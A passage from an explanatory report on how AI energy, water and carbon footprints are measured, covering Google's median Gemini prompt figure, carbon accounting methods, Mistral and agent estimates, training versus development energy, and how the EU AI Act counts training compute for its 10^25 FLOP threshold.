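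Ren is right that the published comparison was unfair. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, complains about the opposite effect, that headlines like The Verge's confirm a common belief that chatbots add noticeably to a person's water footprint. He has a point too, since half a litre of water is enough for roughly 400 to 500 median Gemini prompts, even counting the water used by power plants.

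### The middle prompt and the average prompt

Google reports a median because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest. If nine short questions took 0.24 Wh each and a tenth prompt that required a long chain of reasoning took 3.9 Wh, the mean would be 0.61 Wh and the median 0.24 Wh. If the tenth prompt took 150 Wh instead, the mean would rise to 15 Wh, but the median would still be 0.24 Wh.

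Whether the median or the mean is better depends on the question. *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the aim as showing users the energy behind their own requests. The median is sensible for that purpose, but it can't be used to work out a total, which requires the mean and the number of prompts. Google published neither. The mean and median can differ greatly even without unusual prompts. Mytton reports in *Energy use of AI inference* that the Microsoft team's model puts a billion standard queries a day at 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice the team's own median of 0.31 Wh. If a tenth of the queries involve long reasoning, the daily total rises to about 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

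Google's median is also coarser than a median over individual prompts. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model in the Gemini app, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If a single model had answered all ten prompts in the example, this method would give 0.61 Wh. If the app had sent the long request to a separate reasoning model, it would give 0.24 Wh, even though the people, the questions and the electricity used were the same.

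More data would show how much this matters. In an otherwise admiring review, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton asks for percentiles and for energy per token (the word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit). He also points out that Google never defines a prompt precisely. Ren also faulted the company for not giving the length of the median prompt.

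Google also counted only text prompts in the Gemini app, leaving out images, video, the AI answers in Google Search, and the models it rents to other companies. It excluded training, data storage, the public internet and the user's own device. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. How to divide that energy among messages is also a contested choice.

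The median prompt's energy use can't be scaled up to estimate the whole company's. Alphabet, Google's parent, consumed 44 terawatt-hours of energy in 2025, according to the schedules in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. At the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, that is enough for every person on Earth to send about 60 prompts a day, so nearly all of Alphabet's energy must go to something other than median text prompts.

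### Market-based and location-based carbon

Companies can count the emissions from their electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where they use the power. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power they have contracted to buy, so a contract with a wind farm lowers the result even though the data centre draws the same mix from the grid as its neighbours.

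Google used the market-based method. For 2024 its average was 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh on that basis and 345 grams by location. It then added 0.010 grams per prompt, nearly all of it for manufacturing the chips and servers:

Market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh = 0.023 g, plus 0.010 g = 0.03 g

Location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh = 0.083 g, plus 0.010 g = 0.09 g

So the published figure would have been about three times as high under the other method. Ren and de Vries-Gao told Calma that Google should have published both figures, in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for emissions accounting. Mytton thinks the market-based method is reasonable for an average over a worldwide fleet, but he also wanted the other figure, partly because leaving it out makes it easy to accuse Google of hiding emissions.

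The argument for market-based accounting is that it rewards companies for paying for clean power, but a purchase on paper may not change which power plants run. Alphabet acknowledges that outside Europe the method can credit two buyers with the same clean electricity, because data is missing on what other buyers have already claimed.

The gap between the two methods' results is growing. For 2025, Alphabet reported 15.1 million tonnes of emissions from purchased energy by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method. Contracts put the market-based figure 93 percent below the location-based one in North America but only 16 percent below it in the Asia-Pacific region. Dividing both totals by Alphabet's energy consumption gives roughly 344 and 64 grams per kWh, both slightly low because the divisor includes a little fuel. If a Gemini prompt still took 0.24 Wh, its electricity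 emissions would therefore be about a third lower than a year earlier by the market-based method and unchanged by the location-based one.

Google's public statements use the market-based count. Brandt (2026), the company's chief sustainability officer, reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that operational emissions fell by 2 percent in 2025 while electricity demand rose by 37 percent. Axios led *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) with an 18 percent rise in emissions, the largest Google has reported. Both figures are accurate, but the 18 percent includes the supply chain, where AI hardware manufacturing drove most of the increase.

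### The 33-fold fall in one year

Google also announced that the median prompt's energy use had fallen 33-fold and its carbon emissions 44-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper gave only these ratios as headline results. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) later gave the starting points, 7.91 Wh and 1.43 grams.

Google attributes a 23-fold cut in energy per prompt to better models, which alone would lower the figure from 7.91 Wh to about 0.34, and a further 1.4-fold cut to keeping its machines busier, which brings it to 0.24. Carbon fell further than energy because Google's market-based grid factor also dropped, from 135 to 94 grams per kWh. The 2024 carbon figure can be reconstructed by adding electricity and hardware emissions. Electricity accounts for 7.91 Wh × 135 g per kWh = 1.07 grams. Hardware emissions fell 36-fold to 0.010 grams,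 so they started at 0.36, and the total is 1.43 grams. With location-based factors for both years, the 44-fold fall in carbon becomes about 35-fold.

The product, unit and method stayed the same over the year, but the models changed, and presumably so did what people asked them. "Model improvements" include designs that activate only part of a model for each request, and small models, such as Gemini Flash, that Google trains on the outputs of larger ones. Answering a prompt with a smaller model does save energy, but a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt doesn't mean that the same work on the same system takes 33 times less energy. Vahdat and Dean add that the quality of the answers improved over the period. If so, the substitution is a fair one for most users.

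A small shift in traffic between models can change the median sharply, which makes such a comparison unstable. Suppose an app has two models, one that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and one that uses 7.91 Wh. If the small model's share of the traffic rises from 49 to 51 percent, the middle prompt moves from the large model to the small one and Google's median falls 33-fold, while the mean falls only from about 4.2 Wh to 4.0 Wh. The published data don't show that this happened, and the real change was surely broader than a two-point shift in traffic. But Google did not identify the models that served the middle prompt in either month, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall came from greater efficiency and how much from moving people to a different model.

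Google's total consumption kept growing. Electricity use at its data centres rose 27 percent in 2024. By Axios's count, the company's electricity demand rose a further 37 percent in 2025, and its water consumption rose 34 percent, to 10.9 billion gallons.

### Mistral's 45 millilitres

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), published a month before Google's paper, is a life-cycle analysis, which covers a product from the manufacture of its equipment through to its use. It gives 45 ml of water and 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide for a 400-token response, about a page of text, from Mistral's assistant Le Chat. The consultancy Carbone 4 did the analysis with support from the French environment agency, and two other consultancies audited it. The water figure is about 170 times Google's and the carbon figure about 35 times.

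Training does not explain any of the gap between Mistral's and Google's figures, because Mistral's per-response figures cover only the marginal footprint of an answer. Mistral separately reports that training and 18 months of use of its model Large 2 had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Accounting rules explain part of the gap. Mistral used location-based carbon accounting, and its water figure includes consumption upstream of the data centre. Applying similar rules to the electricity used by Google's prompt closes some of the gap.

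| | Water | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini median prompt, as published | 0.26 ml | 0.03 g |
| Same, with power-plant water and location-based carbon | 1.0 ml | 0.09 g |
| Mistral AI, 400-token response | 45 ml | 1.14 g |
| Gap that remains | 45-fold | 12-fold |

Response length may explain some of the remaining gaps. If the median Gemini answer ran to only 100 tokens, and energy rose in proportion to length, adjusting for Mistral's 400-token page would cut the gaps to about 11-fold and threefold. If the Gemini answer also ran to 400 tokens, length would explain nothing. Model size matters too. Mistral found that impacts are roughly proportional to size, and its figures describe a large model, while Google's median prompt may have gone to a small one. The companies also count hardware differently. Google's carbon figure includes the manufacture of accelerators, processors and memory, but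 its water figure includes no manufacturing, while Mistral's includes the manufacture of servers. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) attributes a significant share of the footprint to hardware and says that poor data from chip suppliers make that share hard to measure.

The figures can't be reconciled any further from public data, because Mistral disclosed neither the energy per response nor a breakdown of the 45 ml. Estimating the energy from Mistral's emissions and water figures gives inconsistent answers. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity on a grid like Google's, at 345 grams per kWh, a response would use at most 3.3 Wh. If all 45 ml came from cooling and power plants at the US rate of 4.2 litres per kWh, it would use nearly 11 Wh. The electricity may have been cleaner and more water-intensive than those averages, or much of the water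 may have gone into making chips. Mistral also measured water with a life-cycle indicator, Water Consumption Potential, without publishing the factors it applied, which could explain some of the difference.

### What companies have disclosed since

OpenAI has published less than either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons of water (Mytton, *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*). The water comes to 0.32 ml, or a little under 1 litre per kWh, which is plausible for on-site cooling but far too low to include the water used by power plants. Altman did not explain what "average" meant or what the energy figure covered. OpenAI's page for students and teachers, *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025, last updated June 2026), cites an outside estimate of about 0.3 Wh from Epoch AI's *How much energy does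 ChatGPT use?* and says that benchmarks for OpenAI's own models are not yet available.

Google's 2026 documents still quote the May 2025 figures. On its sustainability page, Google describes the yearly comparison as a point-in-time analysis and acknowledges that nobody has independently verified it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment published by the German Informatics Society, recommends replacing this kind of self-reporting with independent checks.

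Published comparisons nonetheless mix figures calculated in different ways. In 2026 AB magazine, a publication for accountants, listed 0.03 grams of carbon per query for Gemini, 0.13 to 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.2 to 0.4 for Anthropic's Claude. The Gemini figure is market-based. The GPT-4o range appears to use grid-average accounting, since 0.34 Wh at 345 grams per kWh comes to 0.12 grams. On a location-based count, Gemini's figure is 0.09 grams, and most of its advantage over GPT-4o disappears.

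A larger problem is that a growing share of AI use no longer resembles a chat prompt. The Microsoft team estimated a median of 3.91 Wh for a query with long reasoning, 13 times its figure for a standard one. Agents, which carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly, use far more. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, some 600 times Google's median.

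Hausfather's token counts come from exact logs, but he had to estimate the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it. About 96 percent of the tokens were text the agent had already processed and was re-reading from memory. He assumed that re-reading uses a tenth of the energy of processing fresh text, by analogy with Anthropic's prices. Other methods and assumptions gave totals from 70 to 330 kWh. He is also a heavy user. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) scaled up per-token estimates in a similar way and, by Hausfather's account, put a median session at 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for his own.

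| Estimate | What one unit is | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh |
| Altman, 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Median query to a large model | 0.31 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Median query with long reasoning | 3.91 Wh |
| Ostrovsky | 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh |
| Couch | Median coding-agent session | 41 Wh |
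| Skeptical Science | Mean typed prompt to a coding agent, one heavy user | 150 Wh |

Changing the functional unit can reverse the ranking. Hausfather puts an ordinary chat exchange at around a thousand tokens, so 0.24 Wh per prompt is about 240 Wh per million tokens. His agent used 600 times as much energy per prompt as a chatbot, but only about 53 Wh per million tokens, which is between a fifth and a quarter of the chatbot's figure. The per-token figure is lower because re-reading text takes little energy.

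Mytton suggests counting energy per completed task instead, which would include retries, tool use and every hidden call to the model. In 2026 Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software, published a framework for firms that want to report their own AI use. It lists electricity beside emissions so that firms can see how grids differ. According to Hausfather, the framework's estimates for a single task range from thousandths of a watt-hour for classifying a piece of text to between 50 and 500 Wh for an agent's workflow.

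## Energy for training, experiments and use

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt excludes the energy used to make Gemini. Adding that energy requires deciding which parts of development to count. "The energy of a model" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is the energy of the final training run, which produces the parameters that the developer releases. A wider count covers all the computation used in development, including experiments, failed runs and producing training data. The third is the energy used to run the model over its lifetime.

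For Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the US nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, the first count is 1.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or million kWh) and the second is 12.3 GWh. Nobody can calculate the third, because anyone can download the models and run them without reporting the energy they use.

### The "five cars" estimate

One of the first widely quoted figures for AI's emissions mixed up these meanings. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that a single project had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times its figure for an average car's lifetime emissions, including fuel.

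The project was a neural architecture search by Google researchers, an automated procedure that tries thousands of variants of a model's design and keeps the best. It started from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and found a more efficient version called the Evolved Transformer. Google had not published the energy, so Strubell and colleagues rebuilt it from the number of training steps:

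979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 hours per step = 274,120 hours

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 (PUE) = 656,000 kWh

656,000 kWh × 0.954 pounds per kWh = 626,000 pounds

The speed and power figures are for a machine with eight graphics chips (GPUs) training a large Transformer. The PUE is a global average, and the emissions factor is a US average.

The same table gives 192 pounds for training one large Transformer, so the search emitted as much as 3,300 such trainings. But both numbers appear under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", and parts of the press and several later papers mistook the larger one for the emissions from training a single model.

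Two years later, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. The largest part of the correction came from how the search was run. The Google team had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task, with a smaller Transformer and an eighth of the text in each step, which cut the computation 18.7-fold. The remaining factor of about five came from the equipment. Google's own chips did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the GPUs in the earlier estimate, and the data centre's PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58. The carbon intensity of the electricity made almost no difference, because it was about the same at the Georgia site as the US average.

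In the correction, the factor of 18.7 accounts for a factual mistake, which was understandable because the original paper scattered the relevant details over several subsections. The factor of five is the difference between what such a search would emit in an average data centre and what this one emitted at Google, and both are reasonable things to estimate.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) addressed the confusion between the search for a model design and a single training run. It reported that training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer emits 2.4 kilograms, 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes that some papers had attributed to it. That factor also depends on an accounting choice, because the 2.4 kilograms includes a credit for clean power that Google had bought on the local grid in Iowa. Without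 the credit, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms, which lowers the factor to about 20,000. The actual search used 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 7,500 kWh, and one training run used 30 kWh, a ratio of 250.

Accounts of a model's footprint differ in how much of the search for its architecture they include. Patterson and colleagues compare such a search to a supercomputer simulation that improves the design of an LED bulb. Nobody would count all of the simulation's emissions against every bulb. Google reused the Evolved Transformer, which came from a search, for a chatbot called Meena and saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions on that training alone, 15 times what the search had emitted. This is a good argument for dividing a search's emissions among the models that use its result, but it applies only to successful searches, because a failed one leads to no later models.

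Strubell and colleagues also gave a second example, based on their own logs, which the Google reply did not dispute. To build one small language-analysis model, their team had run 4,789 jobs over 172 days, the equivalent of about 60 GPUs running constantly. Training the model once produced 39 pounds of carbon dioxide, while the whole project produced 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much. Patterson and colleagues agreed that a final run understates the total. They worried that outsiders, who can repeat a final run to check its figures, cannot verify what a developer reports about its experiments.

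### What development adds to the final run

Strubell also co-wrote *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), the first paper to publish measured development energy for large language models. The researchers logged GPU power several times a second while the Allen Institute built models with 20 million to 13 billion parameters. The final runs used 913 MWh, and the 813 development runs before them used 459 MWh.

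Development therefore used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. These two ways of reporting the same result have already caused confusion. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a follow-up on Olmo 3, gives the earlier result as development taking about 50 percent of total compute. In the 2025 study's own data, it took 41 percent of GPU hours and 33 percent of energy. For Olmo 3 it took 82 percent of GPU hours, so the rise was steeper than the follow-up suggests.

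| Olmo 3 | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.95 GWh | 15.9% |
| Experiments, tests and failed runs | 8.3 GWh | 67.6% |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 GWh | 16.5% |
| Total | 12.3 GWh | 100% |

The paper gives the energy used by the final runs and the total energy. The two middle rows are calculated from its emissions figures at 0.332 kilograms per kWh.

Experiments increased because training had more stages. They took 68.5 percent of GPU hours in pre-training and more than 91 percent in every later stage, since each of these stages has its own settings to try out and a short final run. Emissions rose from 493 tonnes for the earlier series to 4,251 for Olmo 3, but part of that increase comes from a change in method. The second study multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers, and the first did not. Without that multiplier, the increase is about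 fivefold instead of almost ninefold.

Olmo 3 also shows how much the system boundary matters when two models share most of their training. The 2026 study's headline figure is that post-training the larger model's reasoning version, which writes out long chains of thought, took 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version (98,464 kWh against 5,659 kWh). Both versions start from the same base model, which took 1,514,671 kWh. If the count includes the base model, the reasoning version took 6 percent more energy than the ordinary one.

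### Final runs at three companies

Commercial developers don't publish how much energy they use for development, but some of their spending is known. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with each company's total spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
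|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their filings to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The cost of the final runs is less certain. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations behind each released model and converted it into dollars by assuming that chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed during pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Those two ranges alone allow a more than fourfold difference between the lowest and highest estimates. MiniMax's high share also depends on a rough guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to 12.2 percent without it.

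These are shares of money, and the energy shares could differ, because chips idle more during experiments and draw less power when idle. Olmo 3, the one case with both measures, suggests that the gap is small, since development took 82.2 percent of its GPU hours and 80.9 percent of its GPU energy.

A company's yearly R&D spending also covers basic research, models it never releases and experiments that benefit the next generation, so a low share for final runs does not mean that each released model cost ten times its final run. Counting all R&D compute can still reverse a comparison between models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was very likely smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. But the company's R&D compute spending was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5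 probably took more compute overall.

### Spreading training energy over prompts

Patterson and colleagues write a model's footprint as its training energy plus the number of queries times the energy of each. Dividing by the number of queries gives the allocation rule for one prompt:

energy per prompt = use energy + training energy ÷ prompts served

The table applies this to Olmo 3, with Google's 0.24 Wh standing in for the use energy.

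| Prompts served | Counting final runs (1.95 GWh) | Counting all development (12.3 GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 1,950 Wh | 12,300 Wh |
| One billion | 2.2 Wh | 12.5 Wh |
| One trillion | 0.242 Wh | 0.252 Wh |

Training accounts for nearly all the energy at a million prompts but only a small share at a trillion. Use energy equals training energy after 8 billion prompts if training includes only the final runs, or 51 billion if it includes all development. These figures are training energy divided by energy per prompt. Training energy falls to 1 percent of use energy after a hundred times as many prompts, or 0.8 trillion and 5 trillion respectively.

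The crossover point also depends on the energy used per prompt. The formula strictly needs a mean, but Google's figure is a median. At 0.73 Wh, the average that Microsoft's researchers modelled, use matches the energy of the final training runs after 2.7 billion prompts. At their 3.91 Wh for a query with long reasoning, it does so after half a billion. How busy the servers are matters even more. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues sent the same 2,400 prompts to their 13-billion-parameter model at different rates. With one request per second, emissions from use would have matched those from training after 1.9 billion prompts. When all the requests arrived at once, so that the GPU could process many together, it would have taken 22 billion.

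Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite outside estimates of tens of GWh for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and a rate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If a model's final training run took 50 GWh and the model answered all of those messages at 0.24 Wh each, use would overtake the final run in 83 days. If development as a whole took 6.3 times the energy of the final run, as it did for Olmo 3, use would need about a year and a half to catch up, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. So for a popular chatbot, the energy of development may matter for as long as the model is in service, even though use soon exceeds the final run.

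### How companies divide computing between training and use

Patterson and colleagues repeat two estimates from 2019 in which inference far exceeded training. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, estimated that inference was 80 to 90 percent of the machine-learning workload, and Amazon's cloud business estimated that it was 90 percent of demand. Both estimates come from articles about new hardware for inference.

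Google measured its energy use directly for one week of April in each year from 2019 to 2021. Patterson and colleagues reported in 2022 that machine learning used 10 to 15 percent of the company's energy each time, and that more than half of that went to inference. They counted research and development as training, along with final runs.

The best recent evidence is in dollars, and it suggests a more even split between building and running models at the leading developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. R&D was projected to take $9 billion of that, a little over half, with most of the rest going to running models. Final training runs would be only about 5 percent of OpenAI's computing if their share of R&D was the same as in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies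 on press reports that training models took about $4.1 billion of some $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025. Those expenses include salaries, so training's share of computing must have been higher than its 42 percent share of total expenses.

These figures conflict with the older ones less than they seem to. A cloud provider mostly hosts customers who run finished models, whereas a leading developer spends heavily on the next model. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), a review with no new measurements, concludes that inference can rival or exceed training over a model's lifetime, which fits both kinds of company. The split between training and inference for the sector as a whole remains uncertain.

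### When training consists of running a model

Training and inference have become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts at a set of problems, a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Writing the attempts is the same operation as answering a user. For the larger reasoning version of Olmo 3, writing the attempts took 87 percent of the energy used in the post-training specific to that version. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the chips that adjust the parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for more of them.

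Synthetic data raises the same problem, because a developer makes it by running a model. Morrison and colleagues count it separately from their 82 percent for development. For Olmo 3, generating data took 2.0 GWh and writing attempts took roughly 1.1 GWh, including experiments and assuming the 1.25 kWh per GPU hour of the final runs. The total of 3.1 GWh, about a quarter of the energy used to build these models, went into running models for no outside user.

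A data centre that classifies work by type of calculation would count that quarter as inference, while classifying it by purpose would count it as training. Purpose is the better rule for spreading energy over prompts, because the formula's use energy covers only users' prompts. If the developer also left the energy for generating the text out of training, neither term would include it.

Whether a training total included post-training mattered little until recently. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training until late 2024, when new methods made it worthwhile to scale up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote its data. Adding the full amount to every small model's total would count the same energy many times, but leaving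 it out would make the small model seem to need less energy than it would have without the larger one.

After an open model is released, other people can train it further. Raza and colleagues argue that fine-tuned versions of a model can together take more computation than the original, and put the total for Meta's Llama 3 at 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU hours of its base training. The 146 documented versions would add only about 1 percent, even at 500 GPU hours each, the top of the paper's range. It would take about 7,700 such versions to reach half of the original computation. That is possible for a popular open model, but nobody has counted the versions.

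### Small per prompt, large in total

Companies that sell chatbots benefit from quoting energy use per prompt, because the figure is too small to alarm customers, and their critics benefit from quoting the total. Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query, multiplied by 2.5 billion messages a day, comes to about 310 GWh a year, or 240 times the 1,287 MWh used to train GPT-3. Bahi and colleagues call it misleading to describe inference as negligible per query when there are so many queries. The per-query figure is still the relevant one for someone deciding whether to send a prompt, but a grid operator needs the total.

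Dividing a total by something larger can also make it look small. The same 310 GWh is less than 0.1 percent of the 415 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The Google papers make similar comparisons for GPT-3, whose training emitted as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York and used 0.012 percent of Microsoft's energy for the year.

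Developers who report only the final training run understate the compute used to build a model, by a factor of about five in GPU hours for Olmo 3. Google's 2022 paper included research and development but reported machine learning's energy use as a share of the company's total. That share stayed below 15 percent for three years, which Patterson and colleagues took as a strong sign that machine learning's energy consumption was not skyrocketing. But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 to 15.4 terawatt-hours over the first of those years, so machine learning at a constant share would have used about a quarter more energy.

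## Counting operations for the EU's 10^25 threshold

Companies can publish the energy used in a final training run and leave out the experiments. In the European Union, a similar choice about training compute can change a developer's legal duties. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest rules for AI models on those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), but it explains only briefly which operations count. Most of the detail is in an annex to the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the European Commission, which enforces the rules on models through its AI Office.

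### Three thresholds

| Threshold | What it applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | A model that can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model. Its provider must document it, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. |
| 10^25 FLOP | A general-purpose model | The Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. |
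| One third of the original model's training compute | A company that modifies someone else's model | The Commission normally treats the company as the provider of the modified model. |

A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Only the 10^25 threshold is in the Act. The other two are non-binding interpretations, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them unless the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act differently.

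The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the provider knows that it will. In practice, the provider has to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, for instance with benchmark forecasts, but its duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

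The 10^23 threshold comes from eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 0.75 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission first proposed a lower value, then raised it after dropping several smaller models from the sample because academic groups and non-profits had trained them for research. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

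The one-third rule is relative to the original model's compute because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification takes more than 2 × 10^25. If the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. In this example, the original developer's failure to disclose its compute would cut the downstream company's limit to a sixth. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present. The documented fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, for example, fall far below it.

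### What counts

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount. For example, a developer might use 0.8 × 10^23 FLOP to update a small model's parameters and 0.4 × 10^23 to generate private training text for it. If the narrow definition excludes text generation, it gives 0.8 × 10^23, which is below the threshold for a general-purpose model, while the cumulative definition gives 1.2 × 10^23, which is above it.

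The cumulative amount generally covers all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Act's preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning seems to count too, since the parameter updates depend on those attempts, though the annex does not mention them.

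The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the public cannot access the data, including the compute for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission reasons that the developer needed all 100 to obtain those 10.

When developers average the parameters of several trained models, or start a new model from the parameters of an old one, the compute used to train the earlier models counts toward the new model's total. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold although neither original was.

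The total can also grow after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model. A model with a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP passes the threshold if its developer later adds more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The Commission expects providers to watch for this.

### What need not count

The annex also has a list of exclusions, which the Commission says may change as technology evolves.

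| Compute that need not count | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | They are purely diagnostic and do not enhance capabilities |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | They help only through lessons that people learn from them |
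| Training the teacher model in distillation | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training | None given |
| Recomputing activations (a model's intermediate results) to save memory | None given |

The exclusion of the teacher model, which critics dispute, covers only the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher generates private training text for the student, the compute used to generate that text still counts, as synthetic data generation.

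The rules count the compute used to generate discarded samples if the developer trains on the rest of the data, but they exclude failed experiments, and this difference can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose pre-training took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and generating a private data set took another 4 × 10^24. If the developer trains on a tenth of the data, the whole 4 × 10^24 counts and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, over the threshold. If the data turn out to be useless and the developer discards all of them, the total is 7 × 10^24. Publishing the data set would also bring the total down to 7 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same as in the first case.

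These exclusions remove most of the development work described in the last section. With energy as a rough proxy for operations, the Commission's rules would count about a third of the work on Olmo 3 if the synthetic data were private and about a sixth if they were public. The exclusions make more sense for a threshold meant to indicate a model's capabilities than they would for an estimate of environmental impact.

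### Two formulas

Providers may estimate training compute from the machines they used or from the design of the model. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

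One of the annex's examples, Model B, is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which gives N × L directly:

200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds

7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. It assumed both the peak speed and the 50 percent utilisation. At 45 percent, the result would be 0.97 × 10^23, which would put Model B just below the general-purpose threshold instead of just above it.

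The architecture formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

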